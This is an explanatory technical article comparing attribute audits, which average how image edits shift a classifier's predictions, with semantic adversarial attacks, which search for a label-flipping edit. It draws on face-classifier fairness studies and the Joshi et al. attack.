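# Attribute audits and semantic attacks on vision classifiers: average effect versus worst case

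## What do an attribute audit and a semantic attack each measure?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as "smiling" or "not smiling", "cat" or "dog". Classifiers often reach the right label by relying on something that has little to do with it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) found that the image encoder of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, recognises teachers by their classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An *attribute* is a nameable property of an image, such as a classroom background, hair colour, eyeglasses or weather.

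Researchers change an attribute of an image and record how the classifier responds for two different purposes. In an *attribute audit*, they apply edits chosen without looking at the classifier's output and measure how far its predictions move across many images. In a *semantic attack*, they search for an edit to each image that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Both methods can use the same classifier, editing software and photographs, and both produce a percentage, but for the same model it can be 10% in the audit and 100% in the attack.

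### The classifier, the editor and the edit

The classifier gives an image $x$ a score $f(x)$, for instance its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the person is smiling. The label $\hat y(x)$ depends on whether the score passes a threshold, usually 0.5. A second program, the *editor* $G$, takes the image and an attribute setting $a$ and returns a new image $G(x, a)$. This notation comes from *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019), where $a$ is a list of numbers with one entry per attribute. For facial hair, a positive entry gives a beard, and a zero or negative entry gives a clean-shaven face.

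An *attribute edit* must leave the correct label unchanged, and whether it does depends on the task. Turning brown hair blond is a fair edit if the classifier detects smiles, but not if it detects blond hair, a common test task on CelebA, a collection of some 200,000 celebrity photographs. Even a permitted edit can be carried out badly. If the editor adds a beard and also lifts the corners of the mouth, a change in a smile classifier's answer is correct and shouldn't be counted as a fault. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, therefore required that the edits in their audit of a smile classifier not affect whether people perceive a smile. They checked this by eye and left a test with a large pool of human subjects to later work.

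### How a generative editor changes one attribute

Denton and colleagues built their editor from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One half of a GAN, the generator, learns to turn a list of random numbers (a *latent code*, here 128 numbers long) into a picture that the other half cannot distinguish from a real photograph. No single number in the code represents an attribute such as a beard, so the team looked for a direction that does. They trained an encoder to estimate the latent code behind a given picture, and ran it on 800 faces annotated as having an attribute and 800 annotated as lacking it. They then fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of codes and took the direction perpendicular to it as the attribute vector $d$. For a face with code $z$, running the generator on $z + \lambda d$, with $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, produces much the same face with more or less of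 the attribute.

Newer editors take a written instruction such as "make the person's hair red". Many are diffusion models, and *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how they work. During training, the model learns to predict noise that has been added to compressed images. To edit a picture, it removes noise step by step, guided by both the text and the original picture. An auditor can hold the instruction's wording fixed across images. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses the same instruction for every photograph, changing only the name of the target race and gender group. The instruction also tells the editor to preserve background, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age.

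Image editors do not reliably change only the requested attribute. Attributes that occur together in the training photographs tend to change together in the edits. When Denton and colleagues added heavy makeup, hair style and hair colour often changed too. Text-guided models also make unrequested changes. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) ran six of these models on celebrity faces and counted about 25 such changes per 100 instructions, typically a new hair colour when the instruction mentioned only the hairstyle. The models made more of these changes to images of men, especially dark-skinned men, and of older people. In a fairness audit, a difference between groups may therefore come from the editor rather than the classifier.

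Edits can also fail in the opposite way, by changing too little. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used a generative editor to replace backgrounds and break a classifier's dependence on them, and a second model checked each result. The accepted edits almost never damaged the main object, but only 14–43% of them changed the background from one type to the other. Human checking is stricter and discards many images. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered the apparent sex of people in CelebA photographs, and 230 of 720 edited pairs passed review by five annotators.

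Edits that fail to change the attribute lower the measured flip rate, while unrequested changes can raise it by adding flips unrelated to the attribute. An automatic check of where the pixels changed catches some errors of both kinds. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the target region and little outside it. Such a check cannot verify that the change inside the region was the intended one.

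### The null edit

An editor alters an image slightly even when the attribute is left at its original setting $a_0$. To isolate the effect of this alteration, researchers make a *null edit*, which passes the image through the editor at $a_0$, and compare $f(G(x, a_0))$ with $f(x)$.

Sometimes the disturbance from the editor itself is negligible. *PRISM* (2025) reports that a classifier's raw scores for medical images barely moved after the editor reconstructed the images without changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in a test on 500 images with a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about pictures. The model changed its answer in 9.4% of cases when the editor removed an object, and in 3.6% when the same editor was instructed to preserve everything. With a prompt that made the model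 reason step by step before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Many of the changes counted in the 13.8% could therefore have come from the editor rather than the missing object.

The null edit should also be the same kind of edit as the real one. A placebo edit meets this requirement because it performs the same operation without altering the suspected attribute, for example by swapping one background for another of the same type. Alavi first used mirror flips, crops and colour jitter as the baseline, and the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits. The false alarms disappeared when Alavi used placebos as the baseline instead.

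Denton and colleagues had less need for a separate null edit because the generator produced both pictures in each comparison. Jung and colleagues compared real photographs with edited ones, so their result includes any flips that the editor itself caused.

### Three quantities

Suppose the images come from a population $P$ and the edits from a distribution $Q$ over a set $A$ of allowed settings. The *average effect* is the mean change in the score:

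$$\text{average effect} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\big[f(G(x,a)) - f(x)\big].$$

When the changes introduced by the editor itself matter, $G(x,a_0)$ replaces $x$ here and in the formulas that follow. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same idea as an average treatment effect, a term used in clinical trials, which is the mean output with the concept switched on minus the mean output with it off, everything else equal.

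An audit intervenes on an attribute because an attribute can accompany a prediction without affecting it. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Given enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Its predictions did not change when they recoloured the bars, so the average effect of colour was zero, yet a method based on correlations gave colour the highest possible importance, 1.0.

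The average effect is signed, so opposite changes cancel. If a beard raises the smile score by 0.2 on half the faces and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average effect is zero. Denton and colleagues mention a version with absolute values, which avoids the cancellation, but they prefer the signed one because they use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in one direction.

The *mean flip rate* looks at labels and ignores scores. It is the share of all image-edit pairs in which the predicted label changes:

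$$\text{mean flip rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(G(x,a)) \neq \hat y(x)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives the complement, the expected share of predictions that survive a random perturbation, under the name "total statistical robustness".

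A flip rate can miss dependence that the score reveals, because a score can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without crossing the threshold. Alavi trained networks to separate cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted cues that each predicted the label. Randomising one cue seldom flipped a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on flips found none of the cues in three of five training runs, while a test based on the change in score found all eight.

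The *worst-case flip rate* is the share of images for which at least one allowed edit changes the label:

$$\text{worst-case flip rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(G(x,a)) \neq \hat y(x)\}\Big].$$

The only substantive change is that a maximum over edits replaces the expectation, which removes the distribution $Q$. An edit that is very rare in practice, such as green hair, counts for little in the mean if $Q$ gives it little weight, but it counts in full in the maximum. Adding edits to $A$ can raise or lower the mean, but it can never lower the worst-case rate. If $A$ contains a single edit, as in the comparison by Jung and colleagues, the two rates are equal.

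A semantic attack tries to find that maximum. Joshi and colleagues define it as the deliberate transformation of $x$ into some $G(x,a)$ that the classifier labels differently, and they use an optimiser to search for the setting $a$. If the original label was right and the edit preserved the true class, the new label is wrong. The experiment measures the *attack success rate*, the share of images for which this particular search found an edit that changed the label. This is a lower bound on the worst-case rate, because the search can miss such edits where they exist. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that, for attacks in general, failure shows only that no adversarial example has been found yet.

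Denton and colleagues audit a classifier by moving each image along directions fixed beforehand. They contrast this with methods that search for the perturbations that most influence the classifier.

### One hundred faces, ten hair colours

Take 100 photographs and ten hair-colour edits, all equally likely, which makes 1,000 image-edit pairs. Three imaginary smile classifiers respond as follows.

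| Model | What happens | Flips in 1,000 pairs | Mean flip rate | Worst-case flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten images flip under all ten colours, the other 90 under none | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| B | Every image flips under exactly one colour | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| C | Every image flips under every colour | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

An auditor who reports only the mean flip rate cannot distinguish A from B, and an attacker who reports only the worst case cannot distinguish B from C. Yet hair colour almost entirely determines whether C's output differs from its output on the original photograph, and has little effect on B's. The mean and the worst case limit each other but do not determine each other. For example, the worst case can never be lower than the mean.

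Breaking the result down by colour only sometimes helps to tell the two models apart. If green is the colour that flips every image in model B, a table by colour shows 100% for green and zero for the rest. But if the flipping colour varies from face to face, with each colour flipping ten faces, every colour has a flip rate of 10%, as in model A. Only counting the flips for each image then distinguishes the two models.

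The example also shows that an attack's result depends on how many colours the attacker tries. On model B, an attacker who tries five of the ten colours at random on each image will succeed on about half the images, although the true worst case is 100%. On model A, one try per image is enough to find every vulnerable image.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) makes a similar comparison for random noise. In its hypothetical example, the classifier is right on 99% of the slightly altered versions of one image but only 1% of those of another. A worst-case test marks both images as non-robust because each has a misclassified neighbour, even though almost any small random change to the second would cause an error.

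The number a researcher needs depends on who chooses the edit. Nobody chooses people's hair colour to fool the classifier, so a finding about fairness or a learned shortcut calls for an average over a stated population and a stated range of edits. Jung and colleagues measured fairness this way and found that an ordinary CelebA classifier for blond hair changed its prediction on 10.26% of their image pairs when the person's apparent sex changed. Some audits nevertheless take their sensitivity scores from a search. In security, an adversary chooses the edit. Someone who wants to evade a face-recognition system can try on spectacles at home until one pair works, and the number of pairs that failed doesn't matter to them.

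## How does an audit estimate how much an attribute drives predictions?

An attribute audit estimates an average, so the auditor must first choose the photographs, the edits, and the version of each photograph that serves as the baseline. The classifier then scores every photograph before and after the edit. The auditor summarises the paired differences and estimates how much they could vary by chance.

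### The photographs, the edits and the baseline

The photographs should resemble those the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. A random sample of CelebA, for example, supports conclusions about celebrity portraits. Auditors often balance the sample instead, so that rare combinations of attributes appear often enough to measure. Jung and colleagues chose their 720 CelebA photographs to cover blond and non-blond men and women equally, although few men in the collection are blond. An average over a balanced sample doesn't describe a natural population unless the auditor reweights it.

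Auditors fix the edits in advance, either as a distribution $Q$ over settings or as a sweep through increasing strengths. They must also decide which accompanying changes belong to the edit. When Denton and colleagues changed the apparent age of a face, its hair colour or baldness often changed too, and they counted this as part of ageing. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) makes the choice explicit with a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which. If the graph has an arrow from youth to grey hair, the editor updates the hair whenever it changes the age, so the measured effect of age includes the effect of grey hair. Holding the hair fixed would exclude that effect.

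Dash and colleagues use a null edit as the baseline, comparing each edited picture with the editor's reconstruction of the same photograph rather than with the photograph itself. Both pictures come from the same latent code, so a blemish that appears in both cannot explain a difference between them. An audit could instead compare the real edit and the null edit with the original photograph, then subtract the null edit's flip rate from the real edit's. This corrects the total but cannot identify which flips came from the editor.

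Auditors then discard failed edits, which changes the mix of images they measure. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* describes filters that rejected an object removal if more than 20% of the pixels changed or if less than half of the changed area lay on the object. The first filter rules out large objects. Together, the filters kept 2,841 of 8,000 candidates in one dataset and 2,466 of 6,000 in another. In the audit by Jung and colleagues, reviewers rejected 57% of the edits to CelebA photographs of women and 80% of the edits to photographs of men. This left about two women for every man in a sample that had been balanced, so the flip rate mostly reflects edits that make women look like men.

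### Four ways to summarise the differences

Suppose an auditor adds glasses to five faces and runs a smile classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

| Face | Score before | Score after | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 | becomes "smiling" |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 | becomes "not smiling" |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 | stays "smiling" |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | stays "not smiling" |
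| 5 | 0.52 | 0.42 | −0.10 | becomes "not smiling" |

Write $\Delta_i = f(G(x_i,a)) - f(G(x_i,a_0))$ for the change on face $i$. The *signed mean change* estimates the average effect, and the *mean absolute change* ignores direction:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i = -0.08, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\Delta_i| = 0.12.$$

The signed figure is smaller in magnitude because face 1 moved in the opposite direction from the others. The absolute figure cannot be negative, so random noise from the editor pushes it up. For a model that chooses among several answers, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* uses a similar quantity called the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities.

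The mean flip rate is 60%. The prediction changed to "not smiling" for 40% of faces and to "smiling" for 20%, a net shift of 20 percentage points away from "smiling".

Directional rates need a stated denominator. Dash and colleagues divide by all images, as in the figures just given. Denton and colleagues divide by the images that started with the same label, so two of the three faces first labelled "smiling" flipped (67%), as did one of the other two (50%). The choice matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 faces start as "smiling" and five flip in each direction, both rates are 5% when divided by all faces, but 5.6% and 50% when divided by the number of faces that started with each label.

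For the fourth summary, the auditor repeats the measurement at several edit strengths and plots a curve of the mean change, or the flip rate, against strength.

### Sampling error

An audit that finds 40 flips among 1,000 photographs, with one edit each, estimates the flip rate at 4%. Another 1,000 photographs from the same population would give a slightly different count. For a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ independent photographs, the 95% margin of error is about

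$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times 0.96}{1000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.8% to 5.2%. To halve the margin, the auditor needs four times as many photographs.

The formula assumes independent pairs, but ten edits of the same face are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from 100 photographs, and the prediction for each photograph flipped under all ten edits or none. The audit would then contain only 100 independent observations, and the margin would be 3.8 points.

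A *bootstrap* avoids this mistake if the auditor resamples photographs instead of pairs. The auditor draws photographs at random with replacement, keeps all the edits of each photograph together, recalculates the summary, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same procedure works for score changes and every point on a strength curve.

A published "plus or minus" may measure something other than sampling error. Jung and colleagues report that changing apparent sex flips 10.26 ± 1.33% of the CelebA classifier's predictions. The 1.33 is the standard deviation over four training runs with different random seeds, all tested on the same 230 pairs. It measures how much the result varies with retraining, not with a new set of faces. By the formula above, the margin from sampling 230 faces is about 3.9 points for a single trained model. In their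 audit of a smile classifier on LFW, a second face collection, 18.06% of predictions flipped across 144 pairs, and the same formula gives a margin of about 6.3 points.

### Edit strength and the decision threshold

Denton and colleagues audited a smile classifier with 89% accuracy on CelebA. Its error rates differed between faces with and without heavy makeup. Among people who were not smiling, the classifier wrongly reported a smile on 19% of faces with heavy makeup and 12% of the others. It missed 4% of smiles on faces with heavy makeup and 10% on the rest. These rates cannot show that makeup causes the errors, because people who wear heavy makeup differ from other people in many ways. Comparing two versions of the same face that differ in makeup removes the differences between people.

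Mistakes in the edit can still distort the estimate. Several CelebA attributes are correlated with smiling, so a direction meant to add makeup might also have added a smile if the team had learned it from the raw data. To prevent this, they made the proportion of smiling people the same in the groups with and without each attribute before computing its direction.

They then varied the strength $\lambda$ from −1, which removes the attribute, to 1, which adds it. The mean score changed roughly in proportion to $\lambda$ for the five attributes they plotted. The effects were larger among faces with initial scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this group the flip-based measure was much larger than the score-based one. A face at 0.49 changes its label if its score rises by only 0.01, which counts as a full flip. The flip rate therefore depends on how many photographs begin near the threshold and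 on how strongly the attribute affects the score.

Denton and colleagues also looked at faces that the smile classifier labeled differently after edits along the directions for youth, blond hair, stubble or heavy makeup. The mouths looked nearly identical before and after, so the classifier was responding to something other than the smile. It was not necessarily responding to the attribute the edit was named for, because the makeup edits often altered hair too. To separate these effects, the team proposed measuring how much people perceive the other attributes to change.

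Human ratings would also help compare attributes. Denton and colleagues gave every direction the same length in the latent space, but equal lengths don't necessarily produce equally visible changes. If makeup has a steeper curve than youth, the classifier may be more sensitive to makeup, or one unit of $\lambda$ may add a lot of makeup but make the face look only a few years younger.

### Skin colour or hair length?

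A year later, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced large-scale human ratings in a test of two gender classifiers. Earlier research had run commercial gender classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa, and found by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. The team's own two classifiers produced the same pattern. However, almost no light-skinned women in those portraits have short hair, so hair length could explain an apparent difference by skin colour.

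The team generated 1,000 sets of eight matched synthetic faces. Each set, called a *transect*, contained every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The team corrected this by adjusting the hair-length direction so that moving along it did not change the predicted values of the other attributes.

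Paid annotators then rated each picture for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake it looked, with five people rating each attribute. Including ratings of the pictures used to learn the directions, the team collected 520,000 ratings in about ten hours. The team also used the ratings as the correct answers for the classifiers. Some edits deliberately changed apparent gender, so a changed prediction was often right, and the team therefore measured errors rather than changes in prediction. They removed fake-looking and ambiguous faces, which cut the set from 8,000 pictures to 5,713, and then removed children and teenagers, leaving 5,335.

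Shorter hair raised the error rate for women and made almost no difference for men. Changing skin colour had no consistent effect. The team also fitted a regression that predicted errors from all the rated attributes at once. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, and skin colour had a negligible one. An engineer relying on the parliamentary portraits would have reason to add more dark-skinned women to the training data, while one relying on the matched faces would have reason to add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

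The editor also had side effects here. It often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably helps explain why longer hair did not increase errors for men. The regression could adjust for facial hair because the annotators had rated it, but it could not adjust for earrings, which they had not rated. The editor tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The earrings could have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women and so hidden a real effect of skin colour. The evidence that skin colour has no effect is therefore weaker than the evidence that hair length has one.

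*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applies the same approach, including synthetic faces and human annotators, to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Jung and colleagues object that synthetic faces may differ from real photographs in ways that affect the result.

### Flips that cancel and flips that do not

Dash and colleagues audited a classifier that predicts whether CelebA's annotators called a person "attractive". They started with 10,000 real photographs from CelebA, which their editor had to reconstruct before changing. They tested seven edits, each on photographs that did not already have the attribute. For comparison, they also mirrored the photographs and made them brighter, two routine operations that they group as affine transformations. The net shift is the share of images whose prediction changed to "attractive" minus the share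 whose prediction changed from "attractive" to "not attractive".

| Change to the image | Labels flipped | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Net shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.9 |
| More brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.1 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | +1.8 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | +15.8 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | +4.1 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | +16.4 |
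| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −2.0 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | +7.3 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | +0.5 |

Brightness flipped slightly more labels than brown hair with pale skin did, so it ranks as the stronger influence by flip rate alone. But its flips went equally often in each direction, while 94% of the flips from brown hair and pale skin went towards "attractive". An auditor looking for systematic favouritism therefore needs the net shift. The flip rate is still worth reporting beside it, because brightness changed the label of one photograph in five even though its net shift was near zero.

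The affine transformations missed the bias because neither changes skin colour alone. Mirroring only rearranges the pixels. Extra brightness lightens the skin, but it also lightens the hair, clothes and background, and a classifier that favours pale skin does not necessarily favour an overexposed picture. General robustness tests like these cannot replace editing the attribute the auditor suspects.

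None of the seven edits changed skin colour alone. Subtracting the net shift for each hair colour from the shift for the same hair colour with pale skin suggests that the paler skin added roughly 14 points with black hair, 12 with brown and 9 with blond. These estimates are rough because the sets of photographs were not identical. The study's text says most flips for blond hair with pale skin went towards "not attractive", but its table shows a net shift towards "attractive". The table agrees with the study's overall conclusion that the classifier favours pale skin with all three hair colours.

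Dash and colleagues treat a net shift above 5 points as significant. This is a judgement about the size of the shift, not a test of whether it arose by chance. The 4.1-point shift for brown hair alone falls below their threshold but is probably real, because its sampling margin with several thousand photographs is below one point.

### Real photographs checked by people

Denton, Balakrishnan, Dash and their colleagues all used images from GANs or closely related models. Jung and colleagues instead edited real photographs, using a diffusion model that follows instructions such as "turn the woman into a man". Five reviewers checked each edit against a guideline of ten features, including the jawline, facial hair and hairline, and an edit was kept only if at least three approved it. The guideline included makeup, although it is not a sex characteristic, because the model tended to remove it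 when turning women into men. Rejecting all of those edits would have discarded too many images, but keeping them means that some of the measured effect of sex may come from makeup.

A second panel of five then examined the surviving pairs. By majority vote, the panel judged that the apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. The panel also checked three other attributes, blond hair, grey hair and smiling, which had stayed the same on average in 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs.

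Larger audits can automate part of this review. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* compares 480 pairs of pictures from the same photographs and finds a mean difference of 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. On a subset of the pictures, the vision-language model GPT-4o recognised the intended race 97.9% of the time and the intended gender every time.

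Jung and colleagues also tested hair length on 160 CelebA photographs. They painted strokes where hair should be added or removed, and a diffusion editor turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. The ordinary blond-hair classifier changed its label on 15.27% of these photographs, compared with 10.26% in the test of apparent sex. The margins of error are about 5.6 and 3.9 points, respectively, so we cannot conclude from these results that hair length matters more.

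They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for giving different outputs to a photograph and its sex-edited version. The flip rate for sex fell to 2.53%, but the flip rate for hair length rose to 20.37%. On ordinary CelebA photographs, the largest gap in error rates between men and women grew from 47 to 51 points. Hair length correlates strongly with sex in these photographs, and penalizing dependence on sex had apparently made the classifier rely more on hair length. An audit of sex alone would have shown a clear improvement, so auditors also need to test the attributes that correlate with the suspected one, especially after someone has tried to remove a bias.

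### What the average is relative to

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that an experimental measurement of bias is a property of the algorithm, not of the population it is used on. This holds only if an edit has the same effect on everyone, but in their own results hair length mattered for women and hardly at all for men. If shortening the hair raised the error rate by 10 points for women and did not change it for men, the average effect would be 5 points in a population that is half women and 8 points in one that is 80% women, with no change to the classifier. Reporting effects by group, as Balakrishnan and colleagues also did, lets readers recalculate the average for their own population.

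The type of image can change the sign of the estimate. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) examines programs that score pictures for aesthetic quality. The measured asymmetry by skin lightness was −0.211 on faces from the image generator SDXL and +0.032 on real photographs. Skin-tone estimates in generated faces are sensitive to lighting and shading, so an apparent skin-tone preference may be a response to how the generator lights a face.

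The average also depends on how the auditor words the edit. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes a text-guided editor that needs a caption of the original photograph. The edit "old" added glasses to a man's face with one caption but not with another. An audit based on the first caption would measure the combined effect of age and glasses. Auditors can reduce their dependence on a single phrase by including several wordings in $Q$ and reporting the results for each.

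The estimate also depends on how strongly the audit changes the attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues varied hair from short to medium, so their result does not cover very long hair. In the sweep by Denton and colleagues, the score changed roughly in proportion to the strength $\lambda$. Averaging over strengths spaced evenly between 0 and 1 would therefore give about half the effect at full strength. Spacing them evenly between −1 and 1 would give an average near zero for every attribute, however steep its curve, because removing the attribute offsets adding it. When a sweep runs in both directions, the auditor should report the curve or its slope instead of a single mean.

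## How does a semantic attack find an edit that changes the label?

In a semantic attack, the attacker runs the classifier on one edit, uses the output to choose the next, and continues until the label changes or the search budget runs out. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a\in A} L\big(f(G(x,a)),\,y\big).$$

The *loss* $L$ is low when the classifier is confident in $y$ and high when it scores another label higher. The set $A$ contains the allowed settings, such as every strength of "older" between −1 and 1. Without such limits, the attacker could push a setting until no recognisable face was left, and a wrong label would mean little. The attacker doesn't need to find the setting that maximises the loss, because any allowed setting that changes the label is enough.

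### Grids, random tries and gradients

The simplest method is grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list of settings. It needs only the classifier's labels, and it finds every label change on the grid. But the number of edits grows quickly with the number of attributes. With ten strengths per attribute, one attribute takes 10 edits per image, three take 1,000 and six take a million. Grid search therefore suits attacks with few parameters, such as those that rotate and shift a picture.

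A cheaper method draws $k$ settings at random and keeps the one with the highest loss, which gives the *worst of k*. Ranking the draws by loss requires the classifier's scores, but labels are enough to check for a flip. If a share $p$ of the allowed settings flips a particular image, the chance of finding at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Random draws can easily miss a flip that occurs in a small part of the range. Ten draws find one 40% of the time when $p$ is 5%, but only 10% when $p$ is 1%.

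Gradient search uses more information. If the editor and the classifier are both neural networks, the attacker can connect them and calculate how a small change in each attribute would affect the loss. Writing $x'=G(x,a)$ for the edited image and $x'_p$ for its pixel $p$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}=\sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}\,\frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial a_j}.$$

For each attribute, the attacker multiplies each pixel's effect on the loss by the attribute's effect on that pixel, and adds up the results. They then change the attributes slightly in the direction that raises the loss, make a new edit and repeat. One calculation covers all the attributes, so the amount of computation doesn't multiply with each added attribute, as it does in a grid search. However, the attacker needs access to the classifier's internal weights (*white-box access*) and an editor that allows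 the same calculation. The search can also stall where no small change raises the loss, even if a distant setting would change the label.

### The attack by Joshi and colleagues

Joshi and colleagues used gradient search to attack a classifier that labels CelebA faces as male or female. Most of their editors were Fader Networks. A Fader Network compresses a face into a code and learns to remove the chosen attribute from that code, so the attribute in the rebuilt picture depends on the setting $a$.

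They adapted a loss from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. If $s_i$ is the classifier's score for the original label and $s_t$ its score for another label $t$, the attack minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\max\Big(0,\; s_i(G(x,a))-\max_{t\neq i}s_t(G(x,a))\Big).$$

This is the original label's lead over its nearest rival, so reducing it serves the same purpose as raising $L$. For a face with scores of 0.9 for "female" and 0.1 for "male", the loss starts at 0.8 and reaches zero when the scores are equal. The study's formula subtracts the scores in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero before the search began, so the order here follows the original Carlini–Wagner loss.

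The search repeats four steps for each photograph:

1. Edit the photograph with the current attribute setting.
2. Run the classifier on the result and calculate the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient with respect to the attributes and adjust them with Adam, a standard optimiser.
4. Edit again with the new setting, and stop if the label has changed or the iterations have run out.

The classifier made few errors before the attack, with an ordinary accuracy of 99.7% according to the study's main text or 95.6% according to its supplement. The team attacked 500 randomly chosen test photographs and compared the gradient search with the worst of ten random settings. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after each attack, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

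| Attributes open to change | Editor | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Fader | 52% | 89% |
| Age | Fader | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | Fader | 14% | 90% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader | 3% | 89% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader | 1% | 81% |
| Eyeglasses, age, smiling | Fader | 3% | 87% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
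| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

When only nose shape could change, the classifier was wrong on 86% of the faces after the gradient search and on 10% after ten random tries. The nose shapes that cause these errors must be uncommon for most faces. If a fifth of the range had flipped the label on each vulnerable face, ten random draws from across the range would have found a flip on about nine in ten of those faces. The random-search results aren't average effects either, because a face counts as an error if any of the ten edits succeeds.

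The result reversed with AttGAN, another face editor. With five attributes, random tries reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while the gradient search left it at 70.4%. The gradient search stops at the first flip, so about 70% of the faces kept their label under every setting it checked. AttGAN's reconstruction alone therefore probably doesn't explain why random settings flipped many more labels. More likely, the gradient search stalled where small changes barely affected the loss, while random draws could land far away. Joshi and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

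When eyebrows are added as a sixth attribute, an attacker can still leave them unchanged and use any of the five-attribute edits. If both tests used the same photographs, the true worst-case accuracy with six attributes therefore cannot be higher than the 32.8% found with five. But the two six-attribute searches only reduced accuracy to 39.4% and 40.4%, so the five-attribute search gave a better lower bound on the worst-case flip rate.

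### Does adding attributes make the attack stronger?

Joshi and colleagues conclude that attacks are more effective when they edit more attributes. With Fader Networks, accuracy after a gradient search fell from 14–52% with one attribute to 1–3% with three. In a second test on an age classifier, it fell from 48–70% to 7–28%. They call single-attribute attacks more powerful in one sentence, but this appears to be a slip, because their results and the explanation that follows support the opposite conclusion.

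These comparisons varied the editor as well as the number of attributes. Each set of three attributes had its own newly trained editor, and the supplement notes that successful multi-attribute editors tended to be deeper and wider. The team also chained single-attribute editors, passing each face through them in turn. Two chains that included nose shape left the classifier with accuracies of 18% and 20%, slightly above the 14% for nose shape alone. The chains also produced blurrier pictures, because each editor added reconstruction error.

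An artificial task built from noisy $10\times10$ images of handwritten digits gave more direct control over the number of free parameters. A small network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the attacker could change an image only within a $k$-dimensional space. The network's accuracy fell as $k$ grew.

They also derived a bound for a simpler case, a linear classifier separating two clouds of points. Collecting the terms that depend on the available directions into a single number $c$, it has the form

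$$\beta \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-kc\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad m\ge kc\epsilon.$$

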